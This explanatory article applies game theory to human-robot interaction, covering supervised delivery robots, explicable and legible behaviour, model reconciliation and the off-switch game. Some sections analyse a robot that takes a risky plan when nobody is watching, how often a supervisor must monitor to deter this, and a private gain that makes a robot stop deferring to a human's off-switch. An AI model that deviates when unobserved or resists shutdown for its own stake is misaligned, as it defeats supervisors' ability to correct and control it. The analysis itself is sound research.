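# Cooperative, adversarial and partly adversarial interaction between humans and robots

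## What makes an interaction between a human and a robot cooperative, adversarial or mixed?

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work with, around and sometimes against each other. One branch of it uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each decision-maker's result depends on what all of them choose. A game is fully cooperative if the human and the robot score every outcome alike, and fully adversarial if they rank the outcomes in opposite order. Much ordinary work is mixed, because their interests align on some outcomes and conflict on others.

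A robot makes decisions only in a limited sense. When roboticists write that a robot "prefers" a plan, they mean that the plan scores better on numerical criteria that a designer, owner or user has given the robot. Those criteria may or may not reflect what the person next to the robot cares about.

### A coffee and a parcel

In *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) give a robot an office errand. It must bring an employee a coffee that is ready in the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk, starting midway between the kitchen and the desk. It can deliver the coffee first and then go back along a long corridor for the parcel, or it can collect both and deliver them together on one tray. The single delivery saves two lengths of the corridor but risks spilling coffee on the parcel, which may not be waterproof. A human supervisor is responsible for the result and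 has other work besides watching the robot.

Each of these options is a plan, or sequence of actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a planning problem using five components: the facts that can be true or false of the world, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A plan is valid if it leads from the starting state to one that satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

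The robot's version of these five ingredients is called the robot's model, written M^R. Both delivery plans are valid in this model, but the single-tray plan has a lower execution cost than the two-trip plan (10 versus 14, as calculated by a standard planning program).

The supervisor also has a model of the errand, called the expected model and written M^R_H, which describes what the robot can do and what it ought to do. The supervisor judges the robot's behaviour against this model. Suppose a strict supervisor's model adds a precondition for loading the parcel, that there is no coffee on the tray. The one-tray plan violates this condition halfway through, so the strict supervisor considers it invalid. A lenient supervisor's model has no such condition. Making two trips is therefore the safe plan, because both supervisors would accept it. Using one tray is the risky plan, because it is less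 work for the robot but only the lenient supervisor would accept it. In the set-up of Sengupta and colleagues, the robot knows which expected models are possible but not which one its supervisor holds.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot can carry out the courses of action consistent with its own model, M^R, while M^R_H describes only what a human expects of the robot, which it may be unable to do. For example, a supervisor might expect a robot with a single gripper to carry a coffee and a parcel at the same time. An observer's surprise also doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake. Adults would be baffled if a toddler played the best move in a chess game, even though the move was right.

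### Players, payoffs and equilibria

The robot can choose a plan by cost alone only if nobody else's choices affect the outcome. If the supervisor's choices also affect it, the errand becomes a game between the robot and the supervisor. Each player has a set of strategies to choose from, and each pair of choices gives each player a payoff, a number that is higher the better the outcome is for that player. A payoff matrix lists these payoffs, with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns. In the matrices below, the numbers are illustrative, and the robot's payoff comes first in each cell.

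Suppose the supervisor helps the robot, and their only goal is to get both items to the employee as soon as possible. The parcel is heavy, so it is best if the robot carries it.

| | Supervisor fetches coffee | Supervisor fetches parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fetches coffee | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Robot fetches parcel | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a common-payoff game, the fully cooperative case, because the two numbers in every cell are the same. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. If the supervisor goes for the coffee, the robot's best response is to go for the parcel, and vice versa. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium is pure if neither player randomises.

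The game has two pure equilibria, one of which is worse for both players. In the worse one, the robot handles the coffee and the supervisor handles the parcel, and each gets 2. If the robot alone switched, both would go to the reception desk and neither would handle the coffee. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) count this problem among the obstacles to teamwork between people and robots in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Most practical problems have several equilibria even when the rewards are identical, and without some signal neither side can tell which one the other is aiming for, so a human and a robot with the same goals can still fail to coordinate.

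In another version of the story, a thief has sent the robot to steal the parcel. The building has a front door and a back door, and the supervisor can guard only one.

| | Guard front | Guard back |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leaves by front | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Robot leaves by back | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's equal loss. It has no pure equilibrium, because whichever doors the two pick, one of them would do better by switching. It does have a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each choice. In this equilibrium, the supervisor guards each door half the time and the robot uses each exit half the time. Each player then does equally well with either door, so neither can gain by changing strategy, and the parcel leaves the building half the time.

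Zero-sum is a slightly narrower idea than adversarial. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) defines an adversarial game only by how the players rank outcomes. One player likes outcome X at least as well as Y exactly when the other likes Y at least as well as X. The payoffs don't have to sum to zero, and both players' payoffs can always be positive. However, if players may randomise in a matrix game, any adversarial game can be turned into a zero-sum game by rescaling or shifting one player's payoffs.

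In the earlier example of the honest errand with a strict supervisor, the robot chooses between making two trips and carrying both items on one tray, and the supervisor chooses whether to watch. Watching takes time, which counts as one point against the supervisor. If the robot loads both items on its tray, a supervisor who is watching will stop it. Otherwise the robot finishes the job with little effort, and the supervisor is responsible for what happens to the parcel.

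| | Watch | Don't watch |
|---|---|---|
| Two trips | 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
| One tray | 0, 1 | 3, −2 |

This is a mixed-motive game. Both players prefer any outcome in the top row to an interrupted delivery, so they share an interest in avoiding an interruption. Their interests conflict in the right-hand column, where the robot gains one point by switching to the tray and the supervisor loses six.

This game has no pure equilibrium either. If the supervisor watches, the robot does better making two trips, but then the supervisor does better not watching. If the supervisor doesn't watch, the robot does better using the tray, but then the supervisor does better watching. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's two options have the same expected payoff. Let q be the probability that the supervisor watches and p the probability that the robot uses the tray. The robot's payoff is 2 for making two trips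 and 3(1 − q) on average for using the tray, and these are equal when q is one third. The supervisor's average payoff is 3 − 2p for watching and 4 − 6p for not watching, and these are equal when p is one quarter. So the supervisor watches one delivery in three, and the robot uses the tray for one in four.

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. The supervisor is indifferent between watching and not watching, so the supervisor's own payoffs do not determine how often to watch. The rate is one in three because that leaves the robot with nothing to gain from the tray. If the tray saved the robot more effort, the supervisor would have to watch more often, even if the supervisor's own payoffs stayed the same.

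### The shared part and the opposed part

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) calls common-payoff and zero-sum games the "polar models" of social interaction. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) split any two-player game into one game of each kind, a cooperative component and a competitive one. If A is the matrix of the robot's payoffs and B is the matrix of the supervisor's, the cooperative component gives both players (A + B)/2, the average of their two payoffs in each cell. The competitive component gives the robot (A − B)/2 and the supervisor the negative of that. The two components add up to the original game, since (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2 = A for the robot and (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2 = B for the supervisor.

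*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves that a game can be split into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game in only one way. If a game had two such splits, subtracting one from the other would give a common-payoff game (v, v) and a zero-sum game (u, −u) whose payoffs sum to zero for each player. Then v + u = 0 and v − u = 0, so u and v are both zero and the two splits are the same.

For the supervised delivery the arithmetic runs as follows.

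| Choices | Original (robot, supervisor) | Shared part, to each | Opposed part, to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trips, watched | 2, 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Two trips, unwatched | 2, 4 | 3 | −1 |
| One tray, watched | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| One tray, unwatched | 3, −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If the robot and the supervisor are a team, they do best when the robot makes two trips and the supervisor doesn't watch. If they are rivals, the robot gets furthest ahead by using the tray unwatched, but the supervisor can prevent that by watching, which limits the robot to −0.5.

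Kalai and Kalai used the split to work out what two players should agree to if they can sign a binding contract and pay each other. Their answer is to play the best cell of the shared part, then adjust each player's payoff by the value of the opposed part, which is the payoff the robot can guarantee itself there and the supervisor can hold it to. Here that value is −0.5, so the robot gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the supervisor gets 3.5. The robot makes two trips unwatched, and the supervisor transfers half a point to it. In a symmetric game, where swapping the players changes nothing, the opposed part is worth zero and both end up with the same payoff, though one may have to pay the other to get there. For the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both would be better off if neither did, *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) computes a value of 3 for each player, the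 same as their payoff from mutual cooperation.

The transfer of money matters here. The worked example in Kalai and Kalai (2011), *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, concerns two hot-dog vendors, who can each set up at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same spot. Without a contract, both go to the beach and earn $400 in total. Under the contract, the $3 vendor has the beach alone and pays the other $160 to take the airport, which leaves them with $440 and $240. Computing (A + B)/2 requires adding the two vendors' payoffs, which is not a problem in this case because both are in dollars.

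A robot's battery charge and a supervisor's reputation have no such common unit. Multiplying all the robot's payoffs in the delivery game by ten, as if someone had recorded its effort in smaller units, changes none of the best responses. The equilibrium also stays the same, with one delivery in three watched and one in four on the tray. *Semidefinite Programming and Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2017) relies on the general fact that scaling and shifting the payoffs leaves Nash equilibria unchanged. But the split changes. The shared part of two unwatched trips is now (20 + 4)/2 = 12, and that of the unwatched tray is (30 − 2)/2 = 14. The supposed common interest is now greatest in the outcome the supervisor most wants to prevent.

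Tripling the robot's payoffs in the theft game makes a successful escape worth 3 to the robot and −1 to the supervisor, so the shared part of that outcome is 1. The two then appear to have a common interest in the theft, even though the game is one of pure conflict.

Payments that influence nobody's choice also distort the split. If the supervisor gets five extra points whenever the robot makes two trips, watched or not, both halves of the split change, even though the supervisor has no new reason to watch or to stop watching and the robot's payoffs stay the same. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* divides any game into four components and puts such payments in a separate "nonstrategic" one. The split into two shows that a single game can contain both shared and opposing interests. But it measures how far along the spectrum a game lies only as well as the exchange rate between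 the players' payoffs allows, and somebody has to choose that rate for a person and a robot.

### Interests, information and intent

A conflict of interests, a difference in information and hostile intent can each occur without the others. Saying that a robot is working against its supervisor whenever it does something the supervisor dislikes conflates the three.

The payoffs in the matrices above show where the players' interests conflict. Players can also differ in what they know when choosing, even if their interests don't conflict at all. Nikolaidis and colleagues give the example of a robot assisting a mechanic on an assembly line. The robot's reward is by definition the mechanic's reward, but the robot does not know what that is. Mechanics have their own ways of doing a job, which the robot has to learn.

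Information and interests affect each other. In *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, Kalai and Kalai (2010) give one of the two hot-dog vendors in their example a perfect weather forecast. By pooling their information and coordinating, the vendors would expect to make $182 between them, against $98.30 when each acts alone. But the joint plan requires the vendor with the forecast to reveal it truthfully and then always take the worse location, which gives that vendor a good reason to withhold it. Sharing the takings equally removes that reason. Missing information can reduce a team's earnings even when its members share the same interests, but it leads to a problem of honesty only when their interests conflict.

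A human and a robot can have different payoffs without being rivals. In another case that Nikolaidis and colleagues describe, a user steers an assistive robot arm by joystick towards the left of two bottles, but the robot's reward is higher for the right one, for instance because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The robot tests whether the user is willing to follow its lead, and goes left if the user insists. Its separate reward represents knowledge about the task, which it tries to make available to the user.

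A payoff matrix does not represent malice. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, played a zero-sum game against him without any ill will. Hostility in the everyday sense appears, if at all, in what a player is willing to do, especially in whether it will deceive. Sengupta and colleagues specify that their robot "is not malicious" and does not lie, meaning that it will not show the supervisor a safe plan and then carry out another. They still assume that it will take the risky plan if it can get away with it.

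An honest robot that means its supervisor no harm may still have reason to deviate from what the supervisor expects, because it may have other jobs to finish and other people to serve. In *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human's Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior*, a short workshop paper from 2021, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati give the example of a self-driving car in a ride-sharing service, whose supervisor expects the shortest route while the passenger wants to avoid hilly roads. They treat such side-goals as one cause of deviation and the robot's ignorance of what the supervisor expects as another. In a longer version of the paper, Sengupta and colleagues add two more side-goals, saving fuel and earning a profit for the company that rents the robot out.

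### Supervision as a middle case

On this basis Sengupta and colleagues place the supervision of such a robot in the middle of the spectrum between full cooperation and full opposition. If the supervisor has to halt the delivery, the robot incurs a penalty for missing the goal, and the supervisor is inconvenienced and takes the blame. They find no such shared interest in the security problems that their model otherwise resembles, where a defender decides when to look for an intruder and the two have no goal in common. Yet the robot also gains by deviating unseen, since using the tray takes less effort and brings no penalty when nobody is watching. Accounts in which the robot's only aim is to maximise the human's reward exclude this incentive.

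Both reasons are sound, but their game includes both the robot's interest in saving effort and its uncertainty about the supervisor, and the interest in saving effort is enough to make the motives mixed. In the 2×2 matrix above, the supervisor is known to be strict, and the conflict is still there. If the robot were just as uncertain but had no interest in saving effort, it would make two trips every time, because everyone accepts two trips.

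The interaction's place in "the middle" can change with the supervisor. If the supervisor is lenient and values a delivery on one tray as much as a delivery in two trips, the bottom row of the matrix becomes 3, 3 when watched and 3, 4 when unwatched. An unwatched tray is then the best available outcome for both players and a pure equilibrium, so their interests no longer conflict. The robot and its costs are the same as before. Only the expected model has changed, and the robot cannot see which one it is dealing with. The workshop paper's term for the interaction, "general-sum game", is accurate but not very informative, because it covers every game whose payoffs need not cancel, including common-payoff games. The claim that the interaction lies in the middle is best read as a statement that it involves both a joint stake and a private saving, not as a measure of its distance from either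 end.

In a fully cooperative interaction, the robot has nothing to gain for itself and considers only the human's goals. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that such a robot can misbehave only because its own model is imprecise or differs from what the human expects.

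## How can a robot that only wants to help still do the wrong thing?

This claim by Sengupta and colleagues allows for two kinds of failure. If a delivery robot's model is imprecise, so that its map shows a locked door as open, the robot will set off on a route that fails. Even with a correct map, the robot may take a route that looks absurd to a supervisor with an older map.

If a locked door blocks the robot's route, the delivery will be late, whatever anyone thinks of the route. A route that looks absurd may be the best one, and its only fault is that the supervisor can't see why the robot took it. But if the supervisor stops the robot, that delivery will be late too.

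### Mistaken humans and incapable robots

A robot's behaviour can look wrong to a person because their models differ, even when the person's model is the mistaken one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. A person steering it may think these steps unnecessary, but a robot that skipped them to please the person could topple over. The difference between the models therefore doesn't imply that the robot should do what the human expects.

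A missing ability fits the claim less well. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm on a wheelchair, and sorts misunderstandings by whether they concern objects or actions, and whether they are general or specific to the present scene. A user may ask for a pineapple when the robot's database has no pineapples, or for a purple mug that the robot hasn't spotted. The user may also ask it to cut an apple, which nobody has trained it to do, or to pour from a thermos that it doesn't register as in its hand.

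In each case the user expects something that is impossible in the robot's model, so the two models differ. Once the user learns that the robot can't cut apples, the models match, but the apple is still uncut. The claim therefore holds only if failing to do the impossible doesn't count as misbehaviour.

A robot's behaviour can look wrong to a human even when both have the same model. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the human can find the best plan in a given model as well as the robot can. Without that assumption, a supervisor with the same map as the robot might not see that a winding route is the shortest. A robot with a perfect map but too little time to search it might also settle for a poor route.

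A more serious gap is that the formalism does not distinguish rules from factual beliefs. The strict supervisor's ban on loading a parcel next to coffee is part of M^R_H, as an out-of-date map would be, and both are recorded as entries that appear in one model but not the other. The robot can correct the map by reporting what it has seen, but nothing it could report about the office would show the ban to be false. A helpful robot should correct the map and obey the ban, so it has to separate the human's beliefs from the human's wishes, and it may be uncertain about those too.

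### Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

To weigh a surprise against other costs, a robot needs a measure of it. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, where a robot adapts its plans to the supervisor's trust, give every plan an explicability score:

EX(π) = −δ(π^E, π)

Here π is the plan the robot carries out, π^E is the plan the human expects, and δ is the distance between them. A score of 0 is perfect, and the score falls as the robot's plan gets further from the expected one. The distance is often measured as how much more the robot's plan costs than the best plan, with both costs calculated in the human's model. A plan is explicable if it scores 0 or close to it.

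Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, illustrate the problem with a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around and the people in the room don't know this, breaking the bulbs may be its cheapest plan. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the robot minimise

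cost + α × distance

where the weight α sets how much extra cost is worth paying to avoid a given amount of surprise.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the motion. The paper showed that making a motion more predictable can make it less legible, and vice versa.

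In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) model an observer who infers the robot's goal using Bayes' rule: P(goal | motion) is proportional to P(motion | goal) × P(goal). Predictable motion makes P(motion | goal) high, while legible motion makes P(goal | motion) high for the true goal.

Suppose a robot hand is reaching for a green object with a red one right beside it, and the observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be the target. Say that a straight reach has a probability of 0.5 if the target is green and 0.4 if it is red. After seeing the start of a straight reach, the observer gives green a probability of 0.5/0.9, or 56%. A reach that swings wide of the red object is less predictable, with a probability of 0.1 if the target is green and 0.01 if it is red. But it is more legible, because seeing it start raises the observer's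 probability for green to 0.1/0.11, or 91%.

The two properties coincide when an efficient motion towards one goal would make no sense for any other. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor whose two ends are the possible goals.

Explicability is closer to predictability than to legibility, because it also compares the robot's behavior with what somebody expected. But when the distance between the two is measured as extra cost, a plan can be perfectly explicable and still hard to predict. If the human's map shows two equally short paths, the distance is 0 for either one, and the human can't tell beforehand which the robot will take. Zhang and colleagues use "predictability" differently, to mean how easily an observer can guess the robot's next subtask, and they compare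 it to what Dragan and Srinivasa call legibility.

### A detour around the rubble

Suppose a robot is crossing a damaged building while its supervisor follows from outside with an old map. The map shows a clear path of 10 steps, each costing 1. The robot has found rubble on that path, which raises the path's real cost to 30. A detour costs 16 on both the supervisor's map and the robot's. The robot can send the supervisor a message about the rubble, which costs 1.

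| Option | Cost | Distance | Cost + α × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected path | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Detour, unexplained | 16 | 6 | 16 + 6α |
| Detour after explaining | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The unexplained detour has a distance of 6 because its cost on the supervisor's map is 16, while the best route there has a cost of 10. After the message, the supervisor's map also shows the rubble, so the detour becomes the lowest-cost route and the distance drops to 0.

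The silent detour is best only if 16 + 6α is less than 17, which means α is below 1/6. Above that, the robot should send the message. The expected path is never the best choice while the message is available, since it costs 30 and the explained detour costs 17.

If the radio fails, the robot has to choose between the options in the first two rows. It takes the detour if α is below 7/3. If α is higher, it climbs through the rubble at almost twice the cost, only because the supervisor expects it to. A designer who sets α high to make a robot considerate can therefore make it do something its supervisor would never have asked for.

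### Correcting the human's model

Sending the message is an example of model reconciliation. The robot keeps its plan and changes the human's model until the plan is optimal in that model too. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it makes the plan optimal in the human's model. A minimally complete explanation does this with the fewest changes.

To see why finding an explanation for the detour takes a search, suppose the supervisor's map has three errors. It omits the rubble, shows an impassable doorway as open on a second route of 12 steps, and shows a flooded storeroom as dry. No route passes through the storeroom. The search then runs as follows.

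1. Start with the supervisor's map as it is. The best route costs 10, so the detour isn't optimal.
2. Try each correction alone. With the rubble added, the best route is the one through the doorway, at 12. With the doorway blocked, or the storeroom flooded, the best route is still the original one, at 10.
3. Try the corrections in pairs. With the rubble added and the doorway blocked, nothing on the map beats 16. The detour is optimal and the search stops.

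The robot reports the rubble and the doorway but not the storeroom. The search tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so the first set that works is as small as possible. To save time, the search first tries corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the human expects.

Each correction must bring the human's model closer to the robot's, so the robot never tells the human anything that contradicts its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this requirement, the same method could generate convenient lies.

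Leaving things out can shorten an explanation considerably. In a block-stacking problem with ten differences between the models, the minimal explanation contained two or three of them, but in a set of logistics problems with five differences, it contained four or five. Finding the minimal explanation can also be slow. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

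A minimal explanation may stop working when the human learns more. For Fetch, it is enough to say that the robot must tuck its arm before driving. If the human later learns that the torso must also be down, the plan looks wrong again, because the human doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso too. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

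Reconciliation in this form also treats the robot's model as correct. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for rubble, its explanation will pass that error on to the supervisor. Bi-directional reconciliation is more natural when either side may be wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which the human and the robot can each prompt a correction.

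Besch and colleagues have built such a system for their wheelchair robot. A language model compares the user's question with the robot's records, so the robot doesn't need a full model of the user. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it's closed, and the system overwrites the record. Users can correct facts about the present scene this way, but teaching the robot a new skill usually still takes an expert.

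### Experiments with people

Zhang and colleagues tested explicable plans on a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavier and so harder for the robot to lift, but people couldn't see the difference. The robot might therefore take extra steps to avoid moving a heavy block, and those steps would seem pointless to an onlooker.

The researchers labelled the actions in plans for 23 such problems by hand, and trained a statistical model on the labels to estimate which actions a person would understand. Thirteen people then watched videos of the robot solving eight new problems, once with the most efficient plan and once with a plan chosen for both efficiency and explicability. They could connect 77.8% of the actions in the most efficient plans to the task of building a tower, compared with 97.3% in the explicable plans. On average, they rated the plans' comprehensibility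 at 6.92 and 9.65 out of 10, respectively. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose test problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to puzzle people. In the training set, the most efficient plan was already the most explicable in 19 of the 23 problems.

To study legible and predictable motion, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human making a direct or exaggerated reach towards one of two neighbouring objects. Some viewers drew the motion they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. The direct reach scored 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. Other viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the exaggerated reach averaged 6.75 and the direct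 one 5.73. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the type of motion explained about 2% of the variation in each.

HERB was an exception, because people didn't find its direct reach more predictable than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move and got five different answers. One thought the robot's big hand would knock over the other object if it reached straight for the target, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the target from above.

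Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In another experiment with the simulated dot, legibility rose as the motion departed from the direct path, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers were less confident halfway through the most extreme version than halfway through a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

A follow-up paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), was the first to test model reconciliation with people, using maps of a disaster site with rubble in different places. In one study, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 routes to a partner whose map was out of date. The 12 people with no limit on what they could say mostly pointed out every difference between the maps. The 10 told to say as little as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

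In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best available. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly. People asked less often when the route was already the best on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to a scoring system that rewarded caution and to the effort of checking a route. These requests are also evidence against the assumption that a human with the right model will recognise an optimal plan.

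The second study also puts prices on the choice between conforming and explaining.

| Robot's plan | Average cost of plan | Average number of facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| What the human expects | 16 | 0 |

On these averages, the lowest-cost plan with a full explanation is best if the communication cost per fact is below 2. The compromise is best between 2 and 7.5, and silent conformity is best only above 7.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of problems.

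In many early studies of legible motion, people sat and watched. Goyal and colleagues instead had people walk back and forth along a hallway, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot came the other way. In the first of two studies, each with 45 participants, the robot's motion signalled either its destination or the side on which it would pass. People walked more smoothly when it signalled the side, especially if it kept adapting the signal to what they did. They also rated that robot as more competent and less demanding. There is little doubt about where a robot in a hallway is going, so signalling its destination more clearly doesn't help people get past it.

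The second study distracted the walkers. Legible motion still helped them walk smoothly, although their ratings didn't consistently reflect the benefit.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that when a person and a robot controlled the same movement, legible motion let the person see which goal the robot had inferred. Users therefore handed over control earlier when the goal was right.

### An attentive audience with one expectation

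Explicable and legible behaviour is worth the extra effort only if somebody is watching. Sengupta and colleagues point out that the earlier work assumes continuous observation, and that an unobserved robot may go back to whatever plan is optimal in M^R. In the rubble example, an unseen detour surprises nobody, so the distance no longer matters and the robot doesn't need to send the message. This is harmless because a supervisor who knew about the rubble would choose the detour too. But in the office errand, the same reasoning leads the robot to put the coffee and the parcel on one tray.

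Goyal and colleagues do not assume that the pedestrian pays full attention to the robot. Their model includes a number for inattention. The higher it is, the more evenly the pedestrian's belief spreads over the robot's possible intentions, and at the extreme the pedestrian learns nothing from the robot's motion. But even a distracted pedestrian is in the hallway with the robot, while a supervisor may be in another room.

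According to Sengupta and colleagues, the earlier work also assumes that all observers share one expectation, which the robot knows or can easily learn. The five answers about HERB count against this, as does the fact that an expectation can change while someone is watching. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes an observer who monitors a taxi's schedule and at first expects light traffic. The observer can infer from the taxi's choice of passengers that traffic is heavy, and then expects different pick-ups for the rest of the trip.

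When the robot doesn't know which model the human has, it can look for an explanation that works for all the likely ones. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes this as an extension of model reconciliation, which originally assumed that the user's model was known. Suppose the robot in the damaged building doesn't know which of two supervisors it is reporting to. Neither knows about the rubble, and only one knows about the blocked doorway. The robot would have to mention both obstacles, at a total cost of 18 instead of 17, even if the supervisor listening already knew about the doorway.

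## Does uncertainty about the human's wishes keep a helpful robot in check?

In an assistance game, the robot's only aim is to do what the human wants, but it doesn't start out knowing what that is. It has to learn this from the human while it works.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by these components:

- a set of states the world can be in
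- one set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a set of reward parameters, written θ, which encode the goal and which only the human can see
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which both players receive
- the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, and of each next state given the current one and the two actions
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count

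Since the reward is shared, this is a common-payoff game. But the robot can't calculate the reward without knowing θ, so it treats the human's actions as evidence about θ. Suppose θ records whether a supervisor minds having a parcel next to coffee, and the robot initially thinks either answer equally likely. The supervisor then moves the parcel to a separate trolley. If a supervisor who minds would do this 90% of the time and one who doesn't would do it 30% of the time, the robot's probability that the supervisor minds rises to 0.9/1.2, or 75%. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's goal, as a person does to infer a robot's goal in legible motion.

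Inverse reward design applies the same reasoning to the reward function a designer writes. The robot treats that function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and remains uncertain about other situations.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to examine whether such a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait; or switch itself off. Both players receive the payoff shown.

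| | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 0 | U |
| Robot acts at once | U | U |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring to the human is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its expected value, E[max(U, 0)], is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching off. So deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

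Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the harmful one.

The robot gains from the switch only because the human's decision depends on U. If a power cut stopped the robot 40% of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that is certain of U also gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never makes a mistake.

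### A private gain

The argument assumes that the robot has no stake of its own. To see how large a stake would undo it, we can give the robot an extra payoff b, which the human doesn't share, whenever the action goes ahead. Acting is then worth 2 + b to the robot, and deferring is worth 6 + 0.6b, because the human allows the action only 60% of the time. This extension and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

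| Private gain b | Acting | Deferring | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 15 | 17 | 15 | −2 |

The robot stops deferring once b exceeds 10, because its private gain then outweighs the harm to the human and it prefers even the bad action to being stopped. The advantage of deferring is 0.4 × (10 − b), so changing the probability of harm changes the size of the advantage but not the value of b at which it disappears.

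The robot's incentive to defer shrinks gradually as b rises, but the human's result stays at 6 for any b below 10 and drops abruptly to 2 above 10. A supervisor who sees only that the robot always asks first can't tell whether b is 1 or 9.

If the possible harms vary in size, the robot defers as long as its private gain b is less than the average harm in the cases where the human would stop it. With the same private gain, a robot may therefore defer when its action could injure somebody, but not when it could only stain a parcel.

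### Owners and several supervisors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with economists' models of a company and an employee, in which the company designs wages so that the employee acts in its interest. They argue that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, has no inherent conflict with the human. Conflict arises because nobody can write a reward function that gives the right incentives in every situation.

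Sengupta and colleagues accept that a robot that is unsure what the human wants may doubt its own plan and hand over control. But they object that the robot has objectives besides that human's reward if a third party rents it out, as with the ride-sharing car, or if it serves several supervisors.

The company's profit in the first case corresponds to b. The off-switch result is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't apply to this robot.

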